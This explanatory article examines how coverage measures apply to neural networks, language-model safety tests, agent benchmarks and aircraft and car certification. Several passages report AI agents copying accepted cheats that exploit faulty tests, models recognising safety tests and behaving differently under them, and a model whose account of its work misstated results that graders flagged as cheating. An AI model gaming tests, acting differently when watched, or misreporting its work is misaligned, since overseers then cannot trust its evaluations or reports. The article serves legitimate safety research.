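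After a cheat had appeared in the file as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The cheats arose on their own in this experiment, so they may have been more common on problems where cheating was easier. Vaid avoided that difficulty in a later experiment by planting up to three accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
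|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These results are better evidence that the examples themselves caused cheating. They also show that gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, often cheated without an example.

Two explanations fit the results, and both are probably partly true. Agents may have learned from the file that cheating was acceptable, or they may just have found code in it that worked. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so labels mattered. But 68% is still high, and when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

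Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem when they continued in the same conversation. Starting with an empty file, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the baseline.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

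The result also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw.

Cheating may also spread less in practice than in an experiment that shows an agent a cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real agents that found and used exploits other agents had shared on a message board, but it cautions that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

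Vaid's agents kept the same weights throughout, so no coverage measure based on the model's structure could have detected the change in risk. A safety test of one agent would have reported the 7%. The cause was partly a bad oracle. In conventional testing, a bad oracle only lets a fault through, but here a check that accepted wrong answers also gave later agents an example to follow.

### Interaction faults in ordinary software

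Conventional software can also fail between its parts. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program calculated the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds. Each program could have reached 100% coverage in its own tests. Some faults also span several places in the code, as the scattered bug fixes at SAP showed.

Software therefore differs from neural networks in degree, but the difference is large. An engineer can check the units of measurement in data passed between two programs, because the connection is explicit and people can write down how it should behave. The failure reports behind combinatorial testing also suggest that failures usually involve few factors, so testers can cover many of the combinations that matter. Nobody writes down what the neurons of a trained network should pass to one another,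 so a tester has no similar list to work from.

### Would readable neurons make coverage meaningful?

Researchers might be able to reconstruct such a list by working out what each unit, or neuron, does. Until recently, most thought individual neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A standard explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons and store them in overlapping patterns. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the concepts.

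In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a misreading. He considered the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. In a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimated that roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation is included.

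More systematic studies suggest the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as the concepts that additional models extract. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert blocks to zero for each piece of text raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of individual neurons written by AI agents, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

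Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron activates on two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both.

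These findings have critics. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That figure is compatible with readable neurons, because knowing what each component does is only part of knowing how they produce an answer together.

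The number of neurons involved is also large and grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000, or 37.9% of its neurons, and the largest needed about 286,000, or 21.5%.

Readable neurons would still solve some problems with neuron coverage. In the early experiments, the choice of threshold was arbitrary and could reverse the results. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top 3% or bottom 3%, which gives testers a reason to count only those activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider and colleagues, 2026) links different concepts to different ranges of a neuron's activation, which could give some meaning to the equal sections used in k-multisection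 coverage.

A coverage report could then list subjects instead of unlabelled units. If a neuron responds to Colorado and no test activates it strongly, the tester can write a test about Colorado. Tigges and colleagues' agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A report that lists subjects would restore the least demanding use of coverage, which is finding what nobody has tested.

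Tests can activate every unit in a network and still miss a fault, even when each unit has a job that anyone can describe. In the four-unit network, two tests activate all the units without exposing the fault. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represented related concepts. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs, and covering each neuron once tests very few of those pairs.

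In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. A model misaligned by fine-tuning could therefore have the same readable neurons as the original, and the same tests could activate nearly all of them in both models. Its coverage might hardly change even if its behaviour became much worse.

No one seems to have run an experiment yet on whether test suites that activate more of these readable neurons find more failures than other suites of the same size. Without one, the percentage of neurons covered has no established connection to safety, however well researchers understand each neuron. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely by breaking them into components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a new focus on detecting misbehaviour that a model's written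 reasoning does not reveal and tracing its causes.

Neurons may be more useful for deciding what to test after an update. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Programmers similarly read the changed lines before choosing which tests to run.

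## Coverage of safety tests for language models and agents

In most safety tests of language models, a tester sends the model requests, or gives an agent tasks to carry out with its tools, and judges what happens without examining the model's neurons. Nobody can list every possible request or sequence of actions, so testers have to choose a shorter list of things to cover before they can report a coverage figure.

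### Who writes the list

The simplest list consists of kinds of harm. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of harmful requests. SorryBench sorts more than 400 requests into 44 categories, while ORBench-Toxic sorts several thousand into 10. A suite with one request for each of the 10 categories would cover 100% of the shorter list but, if each request fits only one of the 44, at most 23% of the longer one.

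For agents, a tester can also count environments, such as an email account or a bank, or the sequences in which the agent calls its tools. The number of possible sequences grows quickly. An agent with ten tools has 11,110 possible sequences of one to four calls, not counting the different recipients, amounts or files that each call could specify.

A coverage tool for conventional software lists every branch in the code, including those the tester forgot. For a language model, people write the list of what to test or ask another model to write it, and leaving something out doesn't lower the coverage score. Suppose a company tests its model on ten kinds of harm, reports 100% coverage, and then realises that it forgot fraud. Adding fraud to the list cuts coverage to 91%, although neither the model nor the tests have changed.

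In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong. They explain unusually clearly how they chose what to test. They began with mistakes that people had shared on social media, added examples from public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams, and sorted the resulting 500 questions into 23 abilities. The final benchmark has questions for 20 of these. Readers can see that analogical reasoning has no questions because the published list still includes it, but a weakness that nobody had noticed would not be on the list at all.

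### Older measures and unusual requests

Measuring coverage of a model's internal activity appears to avoid the need for a handwritten list of what to cover. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied five older measures to four language models with between 125 million and 27 billion weights. They left out measures that need each neuron's range over the training data, because these would have required too many computing resources. Storing the internal activations for just 8,000 requests took 5.2 terabytes. *LeCov* (2024) proposed another set of criteria for language models and tried using them to rank tests and guide the search for new ones.

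Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary questions. They then added 500 paraphrases of questions already in the suite, 500 plainly harmful requests, or 500 jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training to refuse. The table shows the average increase in coverage in the attention layers (those made up of attention heads):

| Measure | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
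|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage (clusters of similar activations) | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

The number of top-k patterns mostly tracked the number of tests. Almost every one of the original 1,500 questions produced its own pattern, so adding 500 paraphrases raised the total by a third. Zhou and colleagues preferred neuron coverage and top-k coverage, which rose little when paraphrases were added, rose more when jailbreaks were added, and rose by similar amounts in different models.

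A rise in coverage from jailbreaks is weak evidence that coverage responds to failures, because jailbreaks are also strange text. Zhou and colleagues did not add 500 new ordinary questions for comparison, but they did replace 500 of the original questions with jailbreaks, keeping the size of the suite fixed. Neuron coverage then rose by an average of 11% in the attention layers but fell slightly in the other main layers, which process each position separately. Coverage also rose in the two of the four models that had no safety training for a jailbreak to get around. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks' unusual templates may be partly responsible for the rise.

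The language-model experiment by Ren and colleagues supports this explanation, because errors added hardly more coverage than harmless changes did. A measure based on causal links between neurons separated the two more clearly in Llama-type models, rising by 0.6 percentage points for errors and 0.1 for harmless changes. But together the tests covered less than 4% of those links. Both studies compared coverage only with failures that the researchers had produced, not with failures that users met later.

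### Coverage of safety concepts

Wei and colleagues argue that most neurons have little to do with safety, so counting all of them mostly adds noise. Their method, Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria (RACC), instead counts directions in the model's internal activity, like those Nadaf linked to emergent misalignment.

To find the directions, the researchers choose 100 harmful requests, balanced across a benchmark's categories, and call them the calibration set. They give each request to the model and record the activations in four of its middle layers. In each layer, they subtract the average and apply principal component analysis. This standard method finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They keep the first 64 directions and treat each as a safety concept. A new request x has a score on concept j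 of

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the list of activations that the request causes, μ is the average over the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction.

Six criteria turn these scores into coverage figures. For example, with three concepts (deception, violence and self-harm) and two test requests, the first request might score 6, 3 and 0, and the second 1, 7 and 3.

| Criterion | What it counts | Result |
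|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Concepts that score above 5 on at least one request | 2 of 3 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Concepts among the two highest for at least one request | 3 of 3 |
| Feature intensity coverage | Sections of each concept's range that the requests reach | 6 of 12 |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Groups of similar calibration requests that at least one test falls into | 2 of 2 |
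| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of concepts that both score above 2.5 on the same request | 2 of 3 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Groups with at least one test far from the centre | 1 of 2 |

The results assume that the range from 0 to 8 is divided into four equal sections, that there are two groups centred on (6, 2, 0) and (0, 6, 6), and that any distance above 3 counts as far. The first three criteria measure coverage of each concept separately, and the others measure coverage of combinations. No request here combines deception with self-harm, so one of the three pairs is uncovered. With 64 concepts, there would be 2,016 pairs.

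Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three models with about 7 billion weights each, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They added different kinds of request to a suite of harmful ones and compared the average change in the six RACC criteria with the average change in five neuron measures:

| Requests added | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neuron measures | ORBench-Toxic, RACC | ORBench-Toxic, neuron measures |
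|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests from the benchmark | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

RACC's clearest advantage over the neuron measures is that harmless requests hardly raise it. Harmless requests raise the neuron measures more than anything else does, so a team could inflate its neuron coverage by adding cooking questions to a safety test.

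The evidence that successful jailbreaks raise RACC scores more than ordinary harmful requests do is much less consistent. On SorryBench, the difference is only about two percentage points. In a later check of the settings on one model, Vicuna, adding more benchmark requests at the default settings raised 10 of 12 scores (six criteria on two benchmarks) by more than adding successful jailbreaks did. Wei and colleagues describe the opposite pattern when discussing this check.

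A harmless request can also score highly. In a published example, the request that covered the most pairs was a question about how the model protects users' data from hackers. It activated 24 of the 64 concept directions at once and so covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs. Wei and colleagues give five of the directions plausible names, based on the requests that score highest on them. But with only 100 calibration requests, many of the later directions probably reflect accidental differences between those requests.

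The calibration set is also, in effect, a handwritten list. In one experiment, the researchers built it from just two kinds of harm, then scored suites of 100 requests that covered both kinds, one of them, or neither. Compared with the suite that covered both, average coverage was 10% lower for the suite that covered one and 25% lower for the suite that covered neither. The researchers present this as proof that RACC measures the intended concepts, which is reasonable. But if a developer forgets to include a kind of harm in the calibration set, RACC will tend to give lower scores to tests that cover it.

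In the experiment most useful to testers, Wei and colleagues started with a pool of requests in which 70% of the jailbreak attempts had failed, and ranked batches of these by how much coverage they added. The first half of the batches contained about 110 successful attempts when ranked by RACC, compared with 89 when ranked by neuron measures. This links coverage to actual model failures, but only on the same benchmark that supplied the calibration set. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial suites may not capture every failure that a real safety audit would meet. They also could not test models whose internal activity is unavailable to outsiders.

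### Unsafe actions that agent benchmarks miss

An agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence. In one example, a user asks an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right message but takes the link from a different, possibly fraudulent one. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for failures like this that existing benchmarks leave out. Their method, SafeAudit, works as follows:

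1. A language model reads each test in a benchmark and writes a rule, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would prevent the unsafe behaviour in that test.
2. A program selects a small set of rules that together prevent all the benchmark's unsafe cases, and a person removes duplicates.
3. A language model invents 25 ways in which using the same tools could go wrong, then writes 20 specific situations for each. The situations vary the user's job and how many decisions the user leaves to the agent.
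4. An agent attempts these 500 tests. The researchers add the rules to its instructions one at a time, and drop a test as soon as a judge model rates the agent's behaviour as safe.

The share of the 500 tests that remain unsafe at the end is the uncovered rate. Chen and colleagues measured it for three agents in four environments from each of three benchmarks. The table gives the average for each benchmark, with the lowest and highest environments in brackets:

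| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (everyday tasks) | 60% (52–70%) | 59% (52–63%) | 20% (11–28%) |
| AgentHarm (harmful uses of tools) | 16% (13–19%) | 8% (6–10%) | 15% (12–20%) |
| ToolSafety (misuse of external tools) | 60% (42–78%) | 22% (6–30%) | 22% (10–35%) |

Chen and colleagues summarise the results by saying that more than 20% of cases were uncovered. The 36 rates average 31%, but every rate for AgentHarm is below 20%. SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than two simpler test-generation methods in 31 of the 36 comparisons.

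The uncovered rate is a share of invented tests, so it does not measure the share of all unsafe behaviour that a benchmark misses. A generator that concentrated on harder situations would raise the rate without any change to the benchmark. The rate also depends on how well the agent follows rules, because a weak agent may break a rule that fully covers the situation. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the rate averaged 9% for GPT-5 and 39% for Qwen3-32B. Both agents faced the same benchmark, so much of the difference must come from the agents.

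A separate check supports this reading. Chen and colleagues had a language model classify the remaining unsafe cases by what went wrong, at which step and in what kind of situation. In most environments, more than half of the cases were new to the benchmark. These new cases show that an agent can pass a benchmark and still act unsafely with the same tools.

When the researchers gradually increased the number of tests from 10 to 100 in two environments, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. They interpret this as progress towards broader coverage, but a plateau could equally mean that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of test. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison with unsafe actions by agents in real use, and the study compares benchmarks only with other generated tests.

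### Unreliable judges and wrong answers

SafeAudit's results also depend on its oracle, a judge model that rates agents' behaviour correctly 91.5% of the time. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a judge based on GPT-4.1, the uncovered rate fell from 56% to 46% in the email environment and rose from 38% to 44% in the banking environment. SafeAudit still found more failures than the simplest alternative under both judges, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

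When unsafe actions are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber real failures, as they can with rare harmful answers. If an agent acts unsafely in 20 of 1,000 tests, and the judge is wrong 8.5% of the time on both safe and unsafe behaviour, the measured failure rate will be about 10% instead of 2%. Even if the agent never acted unsafely, the measured rate would be 8.5%. SafeAudit judges each remaining test repeatedly, which removes some false alarms, but not those where the judge makes the same mistake every time.

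Benchmarks with fixed answers don't need a judge, but their answers can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely checked physics questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions, had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered one of these questions correctly would be marked wrong.

Such errors matter more as models improve. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined questions about images that ten people had each answered, and called the official answer disputed if at most three of the ten had given it. Answers were disputed for 13% of all the questions, but for 53% of those that every model got wrong. A developer who studied only the questions that every model got wrong would therefore spend about half the time on ones with disputed answers. Careful checking may help. In a related benchmark,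 whose builders deliberately kept questions that fooled models but asked extra people to confirm that each could be answered, only 10.5% of the answers were disputed.

A model's explanation of its own work can also mislead a person who reviews the test results. Ordinary software rarely produces a persuasive explanation that presents a failure as a success. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, in which the automatic graders marked several of the model's solutions as cheats. After reading the model's account of its work, peralice at first concluded that the graders were faulty. The graders were right, because the numbers in the account differed from those in the code.

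### Passing once

A coverage report usually counts an item as covered after one test. This is reasonable for a program that always gives the same result for the same input. A language model's answers to the same request vary, so a single pass is weaker evidence about the next attempt. If the model fails on 5% of attempts at a request, one test will miss the problem 95% of the time. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, a tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

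Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently models answer simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in families of four closely related versions and gave them to 18 models several times. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They passed an average of 85.8% of the families when passing required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and related versions.

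All five models had solved every family at least once when allowed repeated attempts, so most of their failures were lapses in something they could do. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

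Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. The failure rates therefore don't apply to simple questions in general, and none of the questions concerned safety. Rewording experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that the same problem can be much worse for harmful requests. A safety suite with one request for each kind of harm could cover every kind on its list even if each result depended on chance.

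### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test helps only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Ordinary code rarely behaves differently under test, and when it does, someone has usually programmed it to. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Language models can recognise tests even if nobody programmed them to.

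Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answers. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Neo Research found similar awareness in Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that these models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

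A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for coverage only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during safety audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test in a way that influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these percentages show how often awareness influenced behaviour, but not whether it made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

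In a small experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice describes the results as tentative.

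Across all environments in the same benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that was not designed as a trap and had real flaws in its grading. Peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the benchmark's comparison of the two models is misleading, and adding more traps would have increased its coverage of cheating without correcting that comparison.

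Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in actual use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them worse.

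These findings may be compatible with peralice's. The line that reduced cheating revealed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. A model can infer from this what the tester wants to see. The effect of awareness then depends on what the model infers is being measured, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Testers can add more harms, tools and environments to a list of test situations, but two situations that match on all of these may still produce different behaviour if only one looks like a test. Hsu and Arnesen could detect the difference because they had records of the same kinds of decision in real use. They did not measure coverage, but records like theirs would let someone check whether models tested with higher-coverage suites later fail less often.

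## Coverage in certification rules and the record of deployed systems

Regulators and companies usually have to approve a system before it has a record of use, so certification rules specify what other evidence they should request. The rules for aircraft and cars formally include code coverage. Newer documents call for developers of learned systems to cover the conditions in which those systems will operate.

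### Aircraft and car software

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the guidance that American and European authorities accept for software on civil aircraft. It assigns software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, and the required testing depends on the level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that tests must cover | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
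| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statement |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | None | None | None |

High-level requirements describe what the software should do, and low-level requirements give enough detail to write the code. Chen explains in a paper on this analysis that every requirement needs tests of normal operation and robustness, and that every test must trace back to a requirement.

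Engineers then measure how much of the code these requirements-based tests run. Tests written only to run more code do not meet the rule. This matters because, in the experiments by Gay and colleagues, test suites generated to reach complete MC/DC sometimes found few faults.

Suppose the software allows reverse thrust when the aircraft is on the ground or when a mechanic has switched on a maintenance mode, and no test uses that mode. Under DO-178C, the engineers have to find out why. There are four possible explanations, each with its own remedy:

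- The requirements describe the maintenance mode, but the testers overlooked it. They add a test.
- The aircraft needs the mode, but the requirements leave it out. Engineers correct the requirements and then write a test.
- Nobody needs the mode. A programmer removes it.
- The mode exists for another aircraft and must never run on this one. Engineers show that nothing can switch it on.

Coverage therefore checks the tests, the requirements and the code against each other. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), written for the previous version of the guidance, describes this analysis as a measure of how complete the requirements-based tests are, and notes that it helps to show that the software has no unintended functions. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the goal is either to show that the tests are adequate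 or to provide data for improving them.

The official reasoning does not treat coverage as an estimate of how many faults remain. Under DO-178C, a software level also does not imply a failure rate. An engineer calculating an aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure therefore cannot enter a failure rate for "Level A software" as they could for a mechanical part whose rate is known.

The good safety record of airliners cannot show how much MC/DC contributes. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, which also cover planning, reviews and control of changes, and no comparable group of airliners flies with software that met all the others but skipped MC/DC. Coverage also cannot help when the requirements themselves are dangerous. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software did what its requirements specified when it repeatedly pushed the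 nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, is more flexible. It has four safety levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. For tests of individual software units, the 2018 edition highly recommends statement coverage at levels A and B, branch coverage from B to D, and MC/DC at D. It sets no minimum percentage, but a team whose coverage is too low must add tests or justify the gap by other means.

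### Machine learning in aircraft

In a conventional program, code that no requirement explains is a warning sign. Nobody writes requirements for the individual weights of a neural network, so the same check is impossible. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has instead proposed "learning assurance", which applies similar discipline to the data and the training process. Its current guidance, EASA (2024), is a concept paper, not a binding rule. It covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight.

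The developer first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a system that finds runways in camera images, these might include distance, angle of approach, light and visibility. The developer must then show that the data represent this domain and that verification is complete across all its dimensions, with no gaps that affect safety.

A single data set may not be both representative and complete. If one landing in 10,000 happens in fog at night, a representative set of 10,000 images will contain about one such image. A developer who wants to cover that condition needs many more, but results from the enlarged set no longer estimate the failure rate in normal use. The developer can keep two test sets or weight the results, as long as nobody presents one figure as evidence of both that rate and coverage of rare conditions.

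How to demonstrate completeness is still partly a research question. From May 2022 to May 2024, EASA ran a project, budgeted at about €1.5 million, to find concrete ways of meeting its learning-assurance objectives. The project's first task was data completeness and representativeness. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, reports that developers still have no further guidance on defining the operational design domain, and proposes a method.

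*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the parameters that define the operating domain and the kinds of data a system could meet in operation, whereas developers of automated cars usually start from scenarios. This makes it easier to check whether an input falls outside the domain altogether, which a percentage of coverage within the domain cannot show.

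An industry standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning is also late. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the guidelines, which will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August of that year, gave June 2026 as the publication target. In June 2026, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. The EUROCAE working group's schedule gives June 2027 as the target for two companion documents, one with supporting information and one on reinforcement learning.

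### Scenarios for automated driving

An automated car can cause a crash when all its parts work as designed, for instance because its cameras do not recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box. ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, so other standards cover these failures:

| Standard | Edition | What it asks developers to do | Role of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Find and reduce hazards that arise without a malfunction | Test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones |
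| ISO 34502 | 2022 | Evaluate automated driving on motorways with test scenarios | Cover foreseeable disturbances to perception, traffic and vehicle control |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Manage the safety of AI components and their data | Show that the data cover the intended conditions of use |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | Build a safety case for the whole vehicle | Justify the chosen coverage as part of the argument |

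ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. None of the four sets a percentage of scenarios that every vehicle must cover.

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A coverage percentage can include only the known scenarios, just as a list of harms used to test a language model can include only known harms.

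Driving records can give some idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, approximates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type by

(types seen exactly once) / (all encounters so far).

If a developer has recorded 100,000 encounters and 300 types of encounter appear exactly once, about 0.3% of future encounters will be of a type not yet on the list. A fleet with a million encounters a day would have about 3,000 of these unlisted encounters daily. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, and it does not show which new types are dangerous.

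ISO 34502 narrows the search by starting from what can disturb a vehicle. Glare can affect its perception, another car can cut in front of it, and a gust of wind can push it sideways. For each disturbance, testers vary quantities such as the distance and speed of the other car. The framework focuses on crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so the vehicle does not have to avoid a crash that no driver could. This keeps the number of scenarios manageable, but a learned system might also fail in situations that a careful human driver would find easy.

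UL 4600 is the furthest from a fixed test list. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. The developer must consider long lists of possible hazards and explain why any of them do not apply. After release, the developer must monitor whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

### One test suite, many percentages

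A scenario-coverage percentage depends on how finely the developer divides the conditions. For example, a system for motorway driving between 60 and 120 km/h might have a suite of 12 tests, one for each combination of three speeds (65, 85 and 105 km/h), two kinds of weather (clear and light rain) and two kinds of road (a straight stretch and an entry lane).

The first division treats all weather as either dry or wet, and all roads as either open road or junctions. Later ones divide dry weather into clear and foggy, wet weather into light and heavy rain, open road into straights and curves, and junctions into entries and exits. The same 12 tests then give these results:

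| Speed | Weather | Road | Combinations | Reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bands of 20 km/h | 2 types | 2 types | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Six bands of 10 km/h | 2 types | 2 types | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| Six bands of 10 km/h | 4 types | 2 types | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Six bands of 10 km/h | 4 types | 4 types | 96 | 12 | 12.5% |

Even with the finest division, the developer can report several coverage figures. The tests reach 7 of the 14 values (six speed bands, four types of weather and four types of road), or 50%. They reach 16 of the 64 pairs of values that combinatorial testing would count, or 25%. If the 12 tested combinations account for 80% of the distance that cars drive, the developer could also report exposure-weighted coverage of 80%.

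Adding a factor has the same effect as dividing one. If all 12 tests took place in daylight, distinguishing day from night would double the number of combinations to 192 and halve the last figure in the table to about 6%.

A rule that demanded 95% scenario coverage would mean little unless it also fixed the factors to be covered, such as rain, and how each is divided, such as into light and heavy. If the developer chose these after running the tests, almost any suite could pass. A regulator could fix them in advance, but a division that suits one system may be wrong for another. One car might drive equally well in light and heavy rain, while another with a different camera might fail as soon as the rain became heavy.

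### What the rules ask of general-purpose models

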